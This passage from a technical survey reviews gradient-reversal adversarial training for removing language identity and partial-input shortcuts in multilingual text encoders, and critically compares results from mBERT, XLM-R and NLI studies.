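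$$d_{\mathcal H}(S,T) = 2\sup_{\eta\in\mathcal H}\left|\Pr_{x\sim S}[\eta(x)=1]-\Pr_{x\sim T}[\eta(x)=1]\right|$$

This divergence is 0 if no classifier in $\mathcal H$ can separate the domains and 2 if one separates them perfectly. A simple way to estimate it is to train a domain classifier, measure its error rate ε on held-out items and compute $2(1-2\varepsilon)$. A classifier that tells English from Swahili with 99% accuracy gives 1.96. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative unless the domain classifier is wrong more than a quarter of the time. During training, the adversary is used to estimate this term, and the encoder is updated to reduce it.

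The third term, β, is at least as large as the lowest combined error that any single classifier in $\mathcal H$ can reach on the two domains, $\min_{\eta^*}[R_S(\eta^*) + R_T(\eta^*)]$. Computing it requires target labels, which the developer does not have, so training cannot measure it or reduce it directly. Training can still increase β, because β depends on the representation, which the encoder changes. In the toy encoder for hotel reviews, where every Swahili review sat at the opposite point from its English translation, the source error and the divergence were both 0. But any head that classifies the English reviews at a given point correctly gets the Swahili reviews there wrong, so the two error rates always add up to 1. β is therefore 1, and the bound correctly allows for a classifier that gets every Swahili review wrong.

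The last two terms account for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. They shrink as $n$ grows and increase with $v$, the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that classifiers in $\mathcal H$ can label in every possible way. For a linear head on mBERT's 768-dimensional output, $v$ is 769. With 10,000 items from each domain and δ = 0.05, these two terms add up to about 3.1, while an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound therefore guarantees nothing at the usual scale of fine-tuning, and it also assumes a representation fixed in advance. It gives a reason why low divergence might help but can't be used to predict how much.

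Experiments on text show that lower divergence between domains can bring little gain in accuracy, and that accuracy can improve even when divergence rises. Ganin and colleagues trained small networks on Amazon reviews of one kind of product and tested them on another, for twelve pairs of products. Gradient reversal lowered the estimated divergence, but average accuracy rose only from 76.1% to 76.3%. Features from an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct corrupted inputs, made the products easier to tell apart and so raised the divergence, yet accuracy reached 80.3% without gradient reversal and 81.3% with it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since its other terms may have fallen.

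The theorem gives less support for removing shortcuts. If a developer treats long and short articles as two domains, the labels differ between them, because that difference is what creates the shortcut. Complete invariance to length can then force the model to make errors. The worked example gives the argument for using gradient reversal in that case.

### Placing the adversary

The reversed gradient only reaches the layers below the point where the adversary is attached. The safest place to attach it is the task head's input vector. If the task head also uses another vector, the cue can reach it that way even when the adversary can't predict the cue. In *Deep Domain Confusion* (2014), Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues had several candidate layers in image networks, and chose both the layer and its width by measuring how far apart the domains were. Ganin and Lempitsky recommend the same approach,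 comparing the average representation of each domain.

A text encoder produces one vector per token and usually a single vector for the whole text. A sentence-level adversary makes one prediction from the single vector, while a token-level adversary makes a prediction from each token. *UniBERT* (Avram, Lupaşcu and colleagues, 2025) averages the token vectors and predicts the language from the average. *Learning an Artificial Language for Knowledge-Sharing in Multilingual Translation* (Liu and Niehues, 2022) predicts it from every token, which avoids having to choose an averaging method.

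The adversary should read the same vectors as the task head. A model that labels each word, for example to find names, reads individual token vectors, and these can reveal the language even when their average does not. If half the tokens in a Swahili sentence are shifted one way and half the opposite way, the shifts cancel in the average, so a sentence-level adversary would miss them while the task head could still use them. For a classifier that reads only the average, a token-level adversary removes more information than necessary. It can also miss a cue that no single token carries, such as sentence length.

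The adversary should be at least as expressive as the task head. Ganin and colleagues derive this requirement from the bound. If the adversary cannot compute every function available to the task head, it underestimates the relevant divergence. A linear adversary paired with a two-layer task head does not meet this requirement. In their image experiments, the adversary usually had two hidden layers of 1,024 units, but only one layer of 100 units for the simplest digits. They call these sizes arbitrary and suggest that tuning them might help.

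### Keeping the two sides in step

Early in training the adversary knows little, so its gradients are mostly noise. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore start with λ at 0 and raise it towards 1. If $p$ is the fraction of training completed,

$$\lambda_p = \frac{2}{1+e^{-10p}} - 1$$

This gives λ = 0.46 a tenth of the way through training and 0.99 halfway through. They did not tune the 10, but *Multi-source Multimodal Progressive Domain Adaption for Audio-Visual Deception Detection* (Lin, Mai and colleagues, 2025) still uses the schedule unchanged. Because $p$ refers to the planned length of training, a developer who plans ten epochs (passes through the data) and stops after two only reaches λ = 0.76. The schedule also fixes the final value at 1, which has no special status. Multiplying the whole schedule by a constant keeps its shape and lets the developer tune the final value.

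λ should scale only the gradient that reaches the encoder. In one version of their update rules, Ganin and colleagues multiply the adversary's own step by λ as well, which would leave it almost untrained while λ is small. In their image experiments they kept that factor at 1, so that the adversary learned as fast as the task head.

Even so, one side can get ahead of the other. In *Adversarial Deep Averaging Networks for Cross-Lingual Sentiment Classification*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2016) found that their encoder learned faster than the adversary. In their version with gradient reversal, they set λ above zero for only one batch in every $k$, which gave the adversary time to catch up. They also used separate optimisers (the routines that turn gradients into parameter updates) for the adversary and the rest of the network. Liu and Niehues alternate between updating the classifier and the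 translation model because training both at once was unstable.

We should expect instability in a min-max problem. In the simplest one, $\min_x \max_y xy$, the saddle point is at zero. If $x$ and $y$ take simultaneous gradient steps of size μ, the squared distance from the saddle point grows by a factor of $1+\mu^2$ each time, so they spiral outwards. Gradient reversal doesn't guarantee convergence to a saddle point, although Ganin and Lempitsky write that their updates converge to one. In practice, simultaneous updates often work well enough. *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017), which trains two classifiers against an encoder to label street scenes, reports that a single step with gradient reversal matched its original three-step procedure. It is reasonable to start with simultaneous updates and, if the losses swing, to try alternating updates before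 other changes.

The data used to choose λ matter more when removing a shortcut than when aligning domains. Ganin and Lempitsky found that adaptation tended to succeed when source-domain error was low and the adversary's error was high, both of which can be measured without target labels. Ganin and colleagues also used reverse validation. They trained a classifier with a given λ, used it to label the target items, trained a second classifier on those labels, and checked the second one against the true source labels. Both methods depend on source data, so they can favor a model that uses a shortcut in those data. A developer removing a shortcut should choose λ on items where the cue and the label are unrelated.

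### When the adversary is too accurate

Plain gradient reversal is weakest when the cue is easiest to read. Let $q$ be the probability that the adversary gives to the true cue, and let $z$ be the corresponding logit, the score that the adversary converts into that probability. The gradient of the adversary's cross-entropy with respect to $z$ is $q-1$. If $q$ is 0.99, the gradient is only −0.01 and the reversed gradient 0.01, so the encoder receives almost no signal to change. This problem, called saturation, is a practical concern with multilingual encoders because language is easy to read from them.

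The usual fix is to give the encoder a different loss, $-\log(1-q)$, while the adversary keeps the ordinary one. The gradient of this loss with respect to $z$ is $q$, so the same confident adversary now gives a gradient of 0.99. Both losses push $q$ down, so the gradient's direction is unchanged. With two domains, this is the same as training the encoder on swapped domain labels. *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (2017), which trains a separate image encoder for the target domain, uses this version. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2018) recommends it because the original gradient vanishes when the adversary converges early.

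Two other losses train the encoder to move the adversary's output towards equal probabilities for all $D$ domains, instead of towards a wrong prediction. *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks* (2015) does this by minimising $-\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d}\log q_d$. The other loss maximises the entropy of the adversary's output, which is also greatest when all probabilities are equal. For two domains, the gradients at $z$ compare as follows, where a positive number means the encoder's step lowers $q$.

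| Loss for the encoder | q = 0.99 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed cross-entropy, log q | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Swapped labels, −log(1 − q) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Cross-entropy with equal probabilities | 0.49 | 0 | −0.49 |
| Negative entropy | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |

Plain reversal pushes hardest when the adversary is already wrong, so it tends to overshoot, which is a problem because a cue that the adversary reliably gets wrong is still present in the representation. The two losses in the lower rows stop pushing at $q = 0.5$ and push in the opposite direction beyond it. Against a confident adversary, entropy saturates almost as badly as plain reversal, but the cross-entropy with equal probabilities doesn't.

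Equal probabilities are the right target only if the batches are balanced. If 90% of the items are English, an adversary that gets no information from the representation should still assign English a probability of 0.9, and an encoder trained towards 0.5 has to distort the representation to change that prediction. Ganin and Lempitsky avoided this problem by drawing half of each batch from each domain.

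It is less clear how much saturation matters in practice. Ganin and Lempitsky tried swapped labels on their images and saw no significant improvement. Liu and Niehues, whose adversary identifies the source language in a translation model, adopted a modified loss because an accurate classifier passed back too little gradient. They print it as $\log(1-q)$, without the minus sign, so it still needs a reversal layer, since minimising it directly would make the language easier to identify. A developer can check for saturation by logging the sizes of the reversed gradient and the task gradient at $h$. If the reversed gradient is a hundredth the size of the task gradient while the adversary's accuracy stays near 100%, a change of loss is worth trying before a larger λ.

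### Wasserstein critics

Saturation also has a geometric explanation. Suppose the English vectors all sit at one point and the Chinese vectors at another, a distance δ away. A good enough adversary separates them perfectly whether δ is 10 or 0.1, so its loss barely changes as the encoder brings them closer. The Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance that one set of points has to move to match the other, equals δ in this example, so it falls steadily as the sets approach each other.

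Chen and colleagues estimate this distance with a critic $Q$, an adversary that returns an unbounded score instead of a probability. The critic learns to make the gap between the average scores of the two languages as large as possible,

$$\max_{Q}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{English}}\,[Q(f(x))] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{Chinese}}\,[Q(f(x))]$$

and the encoder learns to shrink it. The gap estimates the distance only if the critic is Lipschitz, meaning that its score cannot change faster than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Otherwise the critic could widen the gap without limit by multiplying its scores. Chen and colleagues enforce this by clipping every weight of the critic to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each update.

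A well-trained critic still gives useful gradients, so Chen and colleagues train it for five steps for each step of the encoder, with λ = 0.1. In a search over 40 combinations of λ and $k$ on Chinese reviews, this version was more accurate and less sensitive to the settings than gradient reversal. The clipping wastes much of the critic's capacity and can make gradients vanish or explode, so *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (2017) replaces it with a penalty on the critic's gradient. This penalty is used when updating the critic but not the encoder.

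Five critic steps per encoder step take little compute with the small averaging network in those experiments, but much more with a large encoder, because each critic step needs fresh representations. A critic also compares only two distributions, so a model for fifteen languages needs several critics, for example one for each language against the rest. An ordinary adversary handles all fifteen with one classifier.

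### Reversing the loss itself

*HistNERo* (2024), a dataset for finding names in historical Romanian documents from four regions, introduces what looks like a simpler method, called loss reversal. It drops the special layer and subtracts the adversary's loss from the total:

$$L = L_y - \lambda L_d$$

The encoder gets the same gradient from this total as it does with gradient reversal, but the adversary doesn't. If one optimiser minimises the total over all parameters, it trains the adversary to predict the wrong region, because the encoder and the adversary are then both updated to raise $L_d$.

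In the worked example, the adversary's weight starts at 1 and falls until it is negative, at which point the adversary predicts the opposite of the cue. The encoder can then raise $L_d$ further by increasing $b$, which makes the cue easier to read, because a clearer cue makes the adversary's wrong predictions more confident. $L_d$ also has no upper limit, so only a small λ and a cap on gradient size keep training stable.

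The plots in *HistNERo* fit this account. With loss reversal, representations from three of the four regions formed clearly separate clusters, which they had not done before. *HistNERo* treats this separation as a benefit, but the method was meant to do the opposite and produce region-independent features.

Some scores improved. The best model's F1 for finding names rose from 53.3 to 58.8 with gradient reversal and to 66.8 with loss reversal. Across ten models, the paper reports average relative gains of 1.4% and 6.4%, respectively. These averages are doubtful because all ten figures for one model with loss reversal are identical to those for a different model without it. If the gains are real, learning to distinguish the regions may have helped the model, as a second task sometimes does, but they are not evidence for invariance.

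*UniBERT* uses the same subtraction, with a weight of 0.1, to pre-train small multilingual encoders that are meant to be independent of language. The subtraction can have that effect only if the language classifier gets its own update with the ordinary sign. Developers can subtract the loss safely by using two optimisers, one that minimises $L_y - \lambda L_d$ over the encoder and task head only, and another that minimises $L_d$ over the adversary only.

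### Predicting the label instead of the cue

In everything so far, the adversary predicts a cue that the developer has named and labelled, such as language or length. Partial-input shortcuts often have no such label, and some of them rest on patterns that nobody has noticed. For these, the adversary can predict the task label itself from only the part of the input that should not be enough:

$$\text{cue adversary: } L_d = -\log A\big(c \mid f(x)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{partial-input adversary: } L_d = -\log A\big(y \mid f(x_{\text{part}})\big)$$

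In natural language inference, $x_{\text{part}}$ is the hypothesis, and in quality estimation it is the translation without its source. The reversal layer and the updates stay the same. With three balanced classes, the encoder has succeeded when the best possible adversary is right only a third of the time.

The partial-input version covers every cue within the chosen part of the input, including cues the developer hasn't named, but it doesn't address cues that depend on both parts, such as word overlap between premise and hypothesis. It also requires a separate representation of the chosen part. Encoders such as XLM-R normally process both sentences together, so the vectors for the hypothesis already contain information about the premise. The developer therefore has to run the encoder a second time with the premise hidden, and what the encoder learns on that input may not transfer to the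 full pair.

A partial-input adversary also conflicts with the task more directly than a language adversary does, because it penalises the very information that helps to predict the label, whereas the task head may not need language information at all. Some of the penalised information is legitimate. A garbled translation is bad whatever the source sentence was, and an encoder that removes all evidence of quality in the translation also removes the evidence that it is garbled.

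## Removing language identity

Researchers have trained multilingual models against language adversaries since 2016, and their results conflict. Accuracy in new languages rose by more than ten points in some experiments and fell by several points in others. In most of the older experiments, all the labelled examples are in one language, so the adversary can only help by aligning languages. Several newer experiments use labelled examples in every language, so the adversary could also help by removing a shortcut.

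### Before mBERT

ADAN, the sentiment classifier that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2016, averages a review's word vectors and passes the average through a small network. The vectors already placed English and Chinese words with similar meanings near each other. The network learned to predict one to five stars from 650,000 English Yelp reviews, and the adversary compared English reviews with 150,000 unrated Chinese hotel reviews.

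ADAN predicted the right rating for 42.5% of 10,000 other Chinese hotel reviews, compared with 29.1% for the same network without the adversary and 20% for random guessing. A version that first translated the reviews into English with Google Translate got 39.7%. On Arabic social media posts with three classes, the adversary raised accuracy from 48.0% to 54.5%, even with only 600 Arabic sentences to train on.

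The gain did not depend on bilingual word vectors. With random vectors, the network scored 21.7% on Chinese without the adversary and 34.4% with it. This is surprising because an adversary that only matches distributions could just as well match Chinese praise with English complaints, as in the toy encoder for hotel reviews. Chen and colleagues chose their settings and final model using 10,000 labelled Chinese reviews, which may explain the result, since it would let them discard runs with a wrong match. A developer with no Chinese labels could not discard runs this way.

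According to the 2018 version of the paper, the researchers chose a Wasserstein critic over gradient reversal because ordinary adversarial training in effect reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. This measure can jump suddenly, so it gives the encoder less useful gradients. In their tests, the critic was also more accurate and easier to tune.

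Adel, Bryl and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Neural Networks for Cross-lingual Sequence Tagging*, found the opposite. They used a recurrent network to transfer two tasks, dependency parsing and sentence compression, from Spanish to French. Dependency parsing links each word to the word it grammatically depends on, and is scored by the percentage of words with the right link and label. Sentence compression shortens a sentence by deleting words, and a sentence counts as correct only if every decision to keep or delete a word is right. The adversary predicted the language from each token, which worked better than one prediction per sentence.

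| Labelled French data | Parsing, no adversary | Parsing, gradient reversal | Parsing, Wasserstein | Compression, no adversary | Compression, gradient reversal | Compression, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.35 | 64.25 | 62.51 | 0.00 | 9.17 | 1.71 |
| 1,000 sentences | 67.33 | 67.43 | 66.97 | 20.51 | 22.27 | 15.38 |
| 2,000 sentences | 68.51 | 69.05 | 68.14 | 29.06 | 24.89 | 19.66 |
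| All | 80.17 | 80.46 | 80.22 | 29.91 | 30.77 | 29.06 |

Gradient reversal beat the Wasserstein critic in all eight comparisons, but its parsing gains over training without an adversary were less than one point. Even the parser in the top row relied on French labels, because its input included part-of-speech tags from a tagger trained on the full French data.

The compression scores are harder to trust. The test set has only about 115 sentences, so one sentence changes a score by nearly a point. All the other compression scores correspond to a whole number of sentences out of 117, but three of the gradient reversal scores (9.17, 22.27 and 24.89) do not. These three may come from a different set of sentences.

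Adel and colleagues also tried the loss of a generative adversarial network (GAN), which did worse than gradient reversal in seven of eight comparisons. In both the GAN and the Wasserstein versions, the adversary kept identifying the language easily, and the researchers suspect this left the encoder without a useful signal. But their GAN objective, as printed, is the same as gradient reversal with λ = 1. The difference between the GAN and gradient reversal results must come from λ, the sampling or the order of updates, so we can learn more from these experiments about tuning than about which loss is better.

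### Gains with mBERT

In *Adversarial Learning with Contextual Embeddings for Zero-resource Cross-lingual Classification and NER*, Keung, Lu and Bhardwaj (2019) applied a language adversary to mBERT. They fine-tuned the model on 1,000 English Reuters articles to sort news into four classes, and on a separate English corpus to recognise named entities such as people, places and organisations.

Keung and colleagues trained a separate model for each target language. The adversary took the average of the token vectors as input and classified each text as English or the target language. The target-language texts came from the task dataset, without their task labels. The encoder was updated in a separate step with swapped language labels, rather than through a reversal layer. The scores below are averages of four runs.

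| Target language | Document accuracy, no adversary | Document accuracy, with adversary | Named-entity F1, no adversary | Named-entity F1, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 79.8 | 88.1 | 68.6 | 71.9 |
| Spanish | 72.1 | 80.8 | 75.0 | 74.3 |
| French | 73.5 | 85.7 | – | – |
| Chinese | 76.0 | 84.7 | – | – |
| Dutch | – | – | 77.5 | 77.6 |

Document classification improved by 8 to 12 points in these languages, but named-entity recognition improved only in German. The adversary received the average token vector in both tasks, while the named-entity head used the individual token vectors. This may have limited the adversary's effect on named-entity recognition, because individual vectors can encode the language even when their average doesn't.

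Some of the gain in document classification may come from steadier training. Test accuracy in German and Japanese fluctuated less from step to step with the adversary. Keung and colleagues used only English data to choose their settings, and English accuracy is a poor guide to when German accuracy peaks. If accuracy fluctuates less, stopping at the wrong moment lowers the score less, so the average score can rise even if the best score does not.

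They suggest that the adversary worked by aligning the languages. To test this, they machine-translated the English articles and measured the cosine similarity (1 when two vectors point in the same direction) between each article's vector and its translation's. The median rose for all seven languages, for example from 0.74 to 0.94 for German and from 0.65 to 0.84 for Japanese.

These figures lack a control, because Keung and colleagues don't report the similarity of unrelated articles. Suppose an article and its translation have vectors of length 1 with a similarity of 0.74, and training adds the same vector, of length 1.83 and at right angles to both, to every article. Their similarity becomes

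$$\frac{0.74 + 1.83^2}{1 + 1.83^2} \approx 0.94$$

An unrelated pair that started at 0.30 would rise to 0.84 in the same way. The relative positions are unchanged, so a translation is no easier to find than before. A better test is whether each article's nearest neighbour in the other language is its translation.

### Pre-training against a language adversary

Libovický and colleagues continued mBERT's pre-training without task labels, attaching language classifiers to every layer through gradient reversal layers. In each layer, one classifier read the average token vector and another read the vector of the special token that opens each input. Language became much harder to identify, but the adversary did not improve results on a nearest-neighbour test.

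The adversary removed much more language information from the average of the token vectors than from the opening token's vector. A linear probe could still identify the language from the opening token's vector with 79.6% accuracy, down from 93.5%. This matters because many classifiers use that vector as their input.

Results on other tasks barely changed. Libovický and colleagues used the vectors to match words between English sentences and their translations in five languages, and the F1 scores rose or fell by at most one point. For translation quality estimation, the correlation fell from 0.419 to 0.411 with a regressor trained on the vectors of both source and translation.

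A much simpler method, centring, did better. It subtracts each language's average vector from the vector of every sentence in that language. Without further training, this lowered the probe's accuracy on average token vectors from 91.9% to 28.5%, close to the adversary's 23.0%. It also raised the share of sentences whose nearest neighbour was their translation from 77.6% to 83.8%, while the adversary lowered it to 75.5%.

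Centring needs some unlabelled text in each language and a way to identify the language of each input. A language adversary also needs language labels during training, so centring is a natural baseline for it. Keung and colleagues did not include this baseline, so we don't know how much of their gain centring would have achieved.

### Losses with mBERT

Tanti and colleagues used gradient reversal during fine-tuning and found that it hurt performance. They fine-tuned mBERT on English data for two tasks, then tested part-of-speech tagging in 33 languages and natural language inference in the 15 languages of XNLI. They trained the adversary on Wikipedia paragraphs to tell all 33 languages apart.

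They also tried entropy maximisation, which alternates between one epoch of training the language classifier and one epoch of training the encoder to make the classifier's output uncertain. After each run, they froze the encoder and trained a new language probe on Wikipedia. All scores are macro F1, in percent.

| Training | Tagging | Language probe on Wikipedia | Inference | Language probe on Wikipedia |
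|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task head only, frozen encoder | 51.2 | 59.3 | 29.7 | 97.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.6 | 0.5 | 66.3 | 97.2 |
| Gradient reversal | 53.5 | 0.1 | 62.2 | 1.5 |
| Entropy maximisation | 56.8 | 3.1 | 62.1 | 54.3 |

Tanti and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning already makes mBERT less language-specific and that forcing language confusion interferes with the task. The losses are large, but there are two reasons to doubt this explanation.

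Tanti and colleagues tuned each experiment by trying 20 random combinations of settings. Ordinary fine-tuning had 144 possible combinations, and gradient reversal had 576 because it also needed a value for λ. Both gradient reversal runs ended up with the lowest λ in the search, 0.1, and the lowest learning rate for the encoder, $10^{-6}$, so the best values may lie below the ranges they searched.

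Ordinary fine-tuning used an encoder learning rate of $10^{-4}$ on the tagging task and $10^{-5}$ on the inference task. The adversarial runs used a rate 100 times lower on tagging and 10 times lower on inference. With 20 independent draws, the chance of never testing λ = 0.1 together with a given encoder learning rate is $(15/16)^{20}$, or about 27%.

The inference results suggest that the learning rate affected the score. Gradient reversal and entropy maximisation lowered it almost equally, to 62.2 and 62.1, although the probe found far more language information after entropy maximisation. If removing language information had caused the loss, entropy maximisation should have lowered the score less. Both runs used an encoder learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Ordinary fine-tuning at that rate would show how much of the loss comes from slow training, but Tanti and colleagues don't report such a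 run.

Gradient reversal still performed worse, even though its settings were also chosen using labelled development data that included the test languages. A developer doing zero-shot transfer would not have labelled data for those languages.

The other reason for doubt is the language probe. A probe that always names the same one of 33 equally common languages has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/33 for that language, and an F1 of zero for the rest. Its macro F1 is

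$$\frac{1}{33}\times\frac{2\times\frac{1}{33}\times 1}{\frac{1}{33}+1} = \frac{2}{33\times 34} \approx 0.2\%$$

Random guessing would score about 3%, so the probe's scores of 0.1% and 0.5% after the model was trained on tagging are close to what a constant answer would score. A probe gives a constant answer if it has no information about language identity to use, or if its own training fails.

The language probe may have failed because it reused the settings that worked best for the task head. After ordinary fine-tuning on tagging, its learning rate was 0.1, a hundred times the rate for the probe on the frozen encoder. Training on English tags alone seems unlikely to have removed nearly all trace of 33 languages, so the 0.5% result is weak evidence that fine-tuning makes mBERT forget them.

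The learning rate does not explain the low probe scores after gradient reversal, since it was 0.001 in both runs. But a different measurement on the inference data conflicts with the probe scores. Tanti and colleagues clustered the representations without using labels, then measured how well the clusters matched the languages, on a scale from 0% to 100%. The match was 6.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 18.8% after gradient reversal. The representations therefore still contained language information, and by this measure it was more prominent than after ordinary fine-tuning.

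The study is good evidence that this adversary, with these settings, damaged both tasks. It doesn't establish that removing language information caused the damage, because it is unclear how much of that information the adversary removed.

### Labels in every language

In 2023, Avram and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT to identify multiword expressions, such as "give up" or "pay a visit", using labelled data in 14 languages at once, with and without gradient reversal at λ = 0.01. With gradient reversal, average F1 on all expressions fell from 71.37 to 70.80, but on expressions that did not occur in the training data it rose from 42.15 to 43.26. F1 on these unseen expressions rose in 11 of the 14 languages, while F1 on all expressions rose in only four.

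We would expect this pattern if the adversary made the model less likely to memorise expressions separately for each language. It could also arise if the tagger labelled expressions more readily, since average recall on unseen expressions rose from 41.6% to 44.3% while precision fell slightly. The changes are only about a point, and the adversary may have removed little of the language information that the tagger used, because it used only the first token's vector while the tagger used every token.

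In *UniBERT* (2025), Avram and colleagues pre-trained three small encoders, with 19 to 87 million parameters, on Wikipedia text in 107 languages. They combined a language adversary with the usual prediction of hidden words and with training to imitate mBERT. They report no version of these three encoders trained without the adversary, so the paper gives no direct evidence of the adversary's effect.

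They instead argue for the adversary by comparing joint fine-tuning on all languages with fine-tuning on one language at a time. Joint fine-tuning improved their encoders' scores by an average of 7.7%, but improved those of four larger models without an adversary by only 1.2%. The difference is statistically significant, but it could come from size alone, since a small encoder may have more to gain from extra training data. Among their own encoders, the largest gained 3.8% and the two smaller ones 10.3% and 9.1%. Even the largest scored below a compressed version of mBERT with 135 million parameters on all four tasks. In question answering, for example, it scored 44.6 against 55.2 after joint fine-tuning.

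Avram, Antonie and colleagues (2026) report clearer gains in *RoIt-XMASA*. They collected 36,000 Romanian and Italian reviews of books, films and music, with four possible ratings, and trained encoders on labelled reviews in both languages. One adversary predicted the language and another the product type. With both adversaries, average F1 rose from 61.59 to 66.23 for XLM-R and from 58.44 to 62.17 for mBERT. For XLM-R, the gain was 5.2 points in Italian and 2.0 in Romanian.

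These scores come from a single random seed, and the combined gain does not show how much the language adversary contributed. Romanian reviews average 89 tokens and Italian ones 37, and the Romanian music reviews are translations from English. An adversary that predicts the language would therefore also push the encoder to hide a review's length and whether it was translated.

The training method is also a problem. Avram and colleagues subtract the adversaries' losses from the total, as in *HistNERo*, and adjust the weights during training to reduce the loss on validation data. Subtraction removes information only if the adversaries get their own updates with the ordinary sign, and Avram and colleagues describe no such updates. The improvement in sentiment scores may be real, but it is not good evidence that making representations independent of language caused the improvement.

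Speaker-attribute prediction is the task of inferring a person's gender and age from a collection of their texts. Shu, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Cross-Language Speaker Attribute Prediction Using MIL and RL*, tested a language adversary on tweets by 527 users in five languages. They kept the encoders frozen, so the adversary could change only a small network on top. Their system selects the most informative tweets from each user and combines them into one vector.

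The largest gain was in predicting gender with XLM-R, where macro F1 rose from 0.373 to 0.542. Several XLM-R baselines score exactly 0.373, probably because they predict the same gender for every user. Doing so would give 0.373 if just under 60% of the test users were of the predicted gender. Flipping a coin would score about 0.50, so most of the gain comes from no longer giving every user the same answer, and the final model is only slightly better than chance.

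In two of three set-ups with clear figures, the adversary also improved gender prediction with an encoder pre-trained only on English. The benefit may therefore come more from training the small network than from aligning languages. In a second test, on transcribed interviews with 93 speakers in 40 languages, most of the gains were not statistically significant, which Shu and colleagues attribute to the size of the dataset.

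None of the nine studies in this section trains a decoder (a model that generates text) against a language adversary. *RoIt-XMASA* includes four decoders with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but gives them example reviews in the prompt and no adversarial training. The best, Llama-3.1-8B, reached an F1 of 58.43, which rose to 60.15 after further training on 202,141 unlabelled reviews.

### Why the results disagree

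The most useful comparison is between Keung and colleagues, who found large gains, and Tanti and colleagues, who found losses. Both fine-tuned mBERT on English labels and tested it in other languages, but their experiments differed in almost every other way.

| | Keung and colleagues | Tanti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Languages the adversary had to distinguish | English and one other | 33 |
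| Text for the adversary | Same dataset as the task | Wikipedia |
| Labelled English data | 1,000 documents for classification | 18,906 sentences for tagging, 351,340 pairs for inference |
| Strength of the adversary | Encoder update at 1/100 of the task's learning rate | λ = 0.1 |
| Data for choosing settings | English only | Included the test languages |

The strength of the baseline explains part of the pattern. ADAN's baseline was barely better than guessing in Chinese, so it had a lot of room to improve. In named-entity recognition, mBERT's F1 was 91.1 in English. Of the three other languages, only German, which was furthest behind, clearly improved. But a weak baseline doesn't guarantee improvement. Tanti and colleagues' tagger had a macro F1 of only 59.6, and gradient reversal made it worse.

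**The task's need for grammar** is a plausible explanation, because languages differ more in grammar than in the topics people write about. An encoder can sort news articles by subject without identifying their language, but a tagger may need language-specific information, such as the fact that adjectives usually follow nouns in Spanish. The evidence is mixed. Tanti and colleagues found that gradient reversal lowered scores by 6.1 points in tagging, but also by 4.1 in inference, which depends more on meaning. Adel and colleagues found that adversarial training improved part-of-speech tagging by several points, although accuracy in the target language was still only 45%.

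Tuning probably explains more of the losses. Keung and colleagues applied much weaker adversarial pressure to the encoder, and the multiword-expression study set λ to 0.01, a tenth of the lowest value that Tanti and colleagues tried. These strengths are not directly comparable, because the common optimisers rescale gradients. Still, the selected settings were at the edge of the search range, and the losses on inference were equal despite very different amounts of language information. Both findings suggest that better tuning would have reduced the losses.

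The adversary's languages and text may matter as much. An encoder trained to make English and German indistinguishable can specialise in that pair, while one trained to do the same for 33 languages must make them all alike at once. Keung and colleagues' adversary was trained on news in every language, so hiding the language also brought the target-language articles closer to the English ones that the task head learned from. Tanti and colleagues trained their adversary on encyclopedia paragraphs but their inference head on pairs of short sentences. An encoder could learn to remove language identity from one kind of text but not the other.

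No study has varied these factors one at a time. A good start would be to repeat Tanti and colleagues' inference experiment with an adversary that distinguishes English from one target language and receives unlabelled sentence pairs from the task. The experiment should test several values of λ below 0.1, with centring and ordinary fine-tuning at the same encoder learning rate as baselines. If gradient reversal still performs worse than both, poor tuning and unsuitable text become much less likely explanations.

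## Removing cues found in only one part of the input

Some cues have no labels of their own, such as the stock phrases crowd workers use when they write hypotheses, or the ways a fluent translation can hide a mistake. Researchers target these cues with a partial-input adversary, which tries to guess the task label from one part of the input. The design comes from work on English inference data, where it brought small gains on other datasets. In translation quality estimation, it made predictions worse for all seven language pairs tested.

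### Adversaries that read only the hypothesis

*On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019) uses InferSent, an English network from 2017 that encodes the premise and hypothesis separately. InferSent's classifier receives both vectors, their difference and their element-wise product. The adversary receives only the hypothesis vector and predicts entailment, contradiction or neutral. Its reversed gradient changes the hypothesis encoder but not the premise encoder.

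A companion paper, *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019), derives this design from a different goal. Suppose a model had to recover the premise $P$ from the hypothesis $H$ and the label $y$. Spotting "not" in the hypothesis would be no help, because the label is already given. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log p(P\mid y,H) = \log p(y\mid P,H) - \log p(y\mid H) + \log p(P\mid H)$$

Ordinary training maximises the first term on the right. The second term is the score of a hypothesis-only classifier, and its minus sign comes from gradient reversal. The paper treats the last term as a constant.

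The method works on a toy dataset in which the premise entails the hypothesis if both start with the same letter. In the training data, every entailed hypothesis also ends in an extra "c". A model trained the ordinary way learned only to look for the "c" and got 50% on test data without it. With strong enough reversal, the model got 100%. The adversary reads only the hypothesis vector, so the encoder can drop the "c" from that vector and the classifier can still find the label by comparing the first letters. An adversary attached to a representation of the whole pair would fail, because that representation has to reveal the label and the "c" matches the label in every training item.

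On SNLI, the adversary lowered accuracy only slightly, from 84.2% to 83.6%. The cue remained in the hypothesis vectors even though the adversary predicted the label poorly by the end of training. A new classifier trained on the frozen vectors did almost as well as an ordinary hypothesis-only model, which gets about 69%. One likely reason is that InferSent starts from fixed word vectors, which the adversary cannot change. A hypothesis-only classifier reached 63% even when the encoder had random weights.

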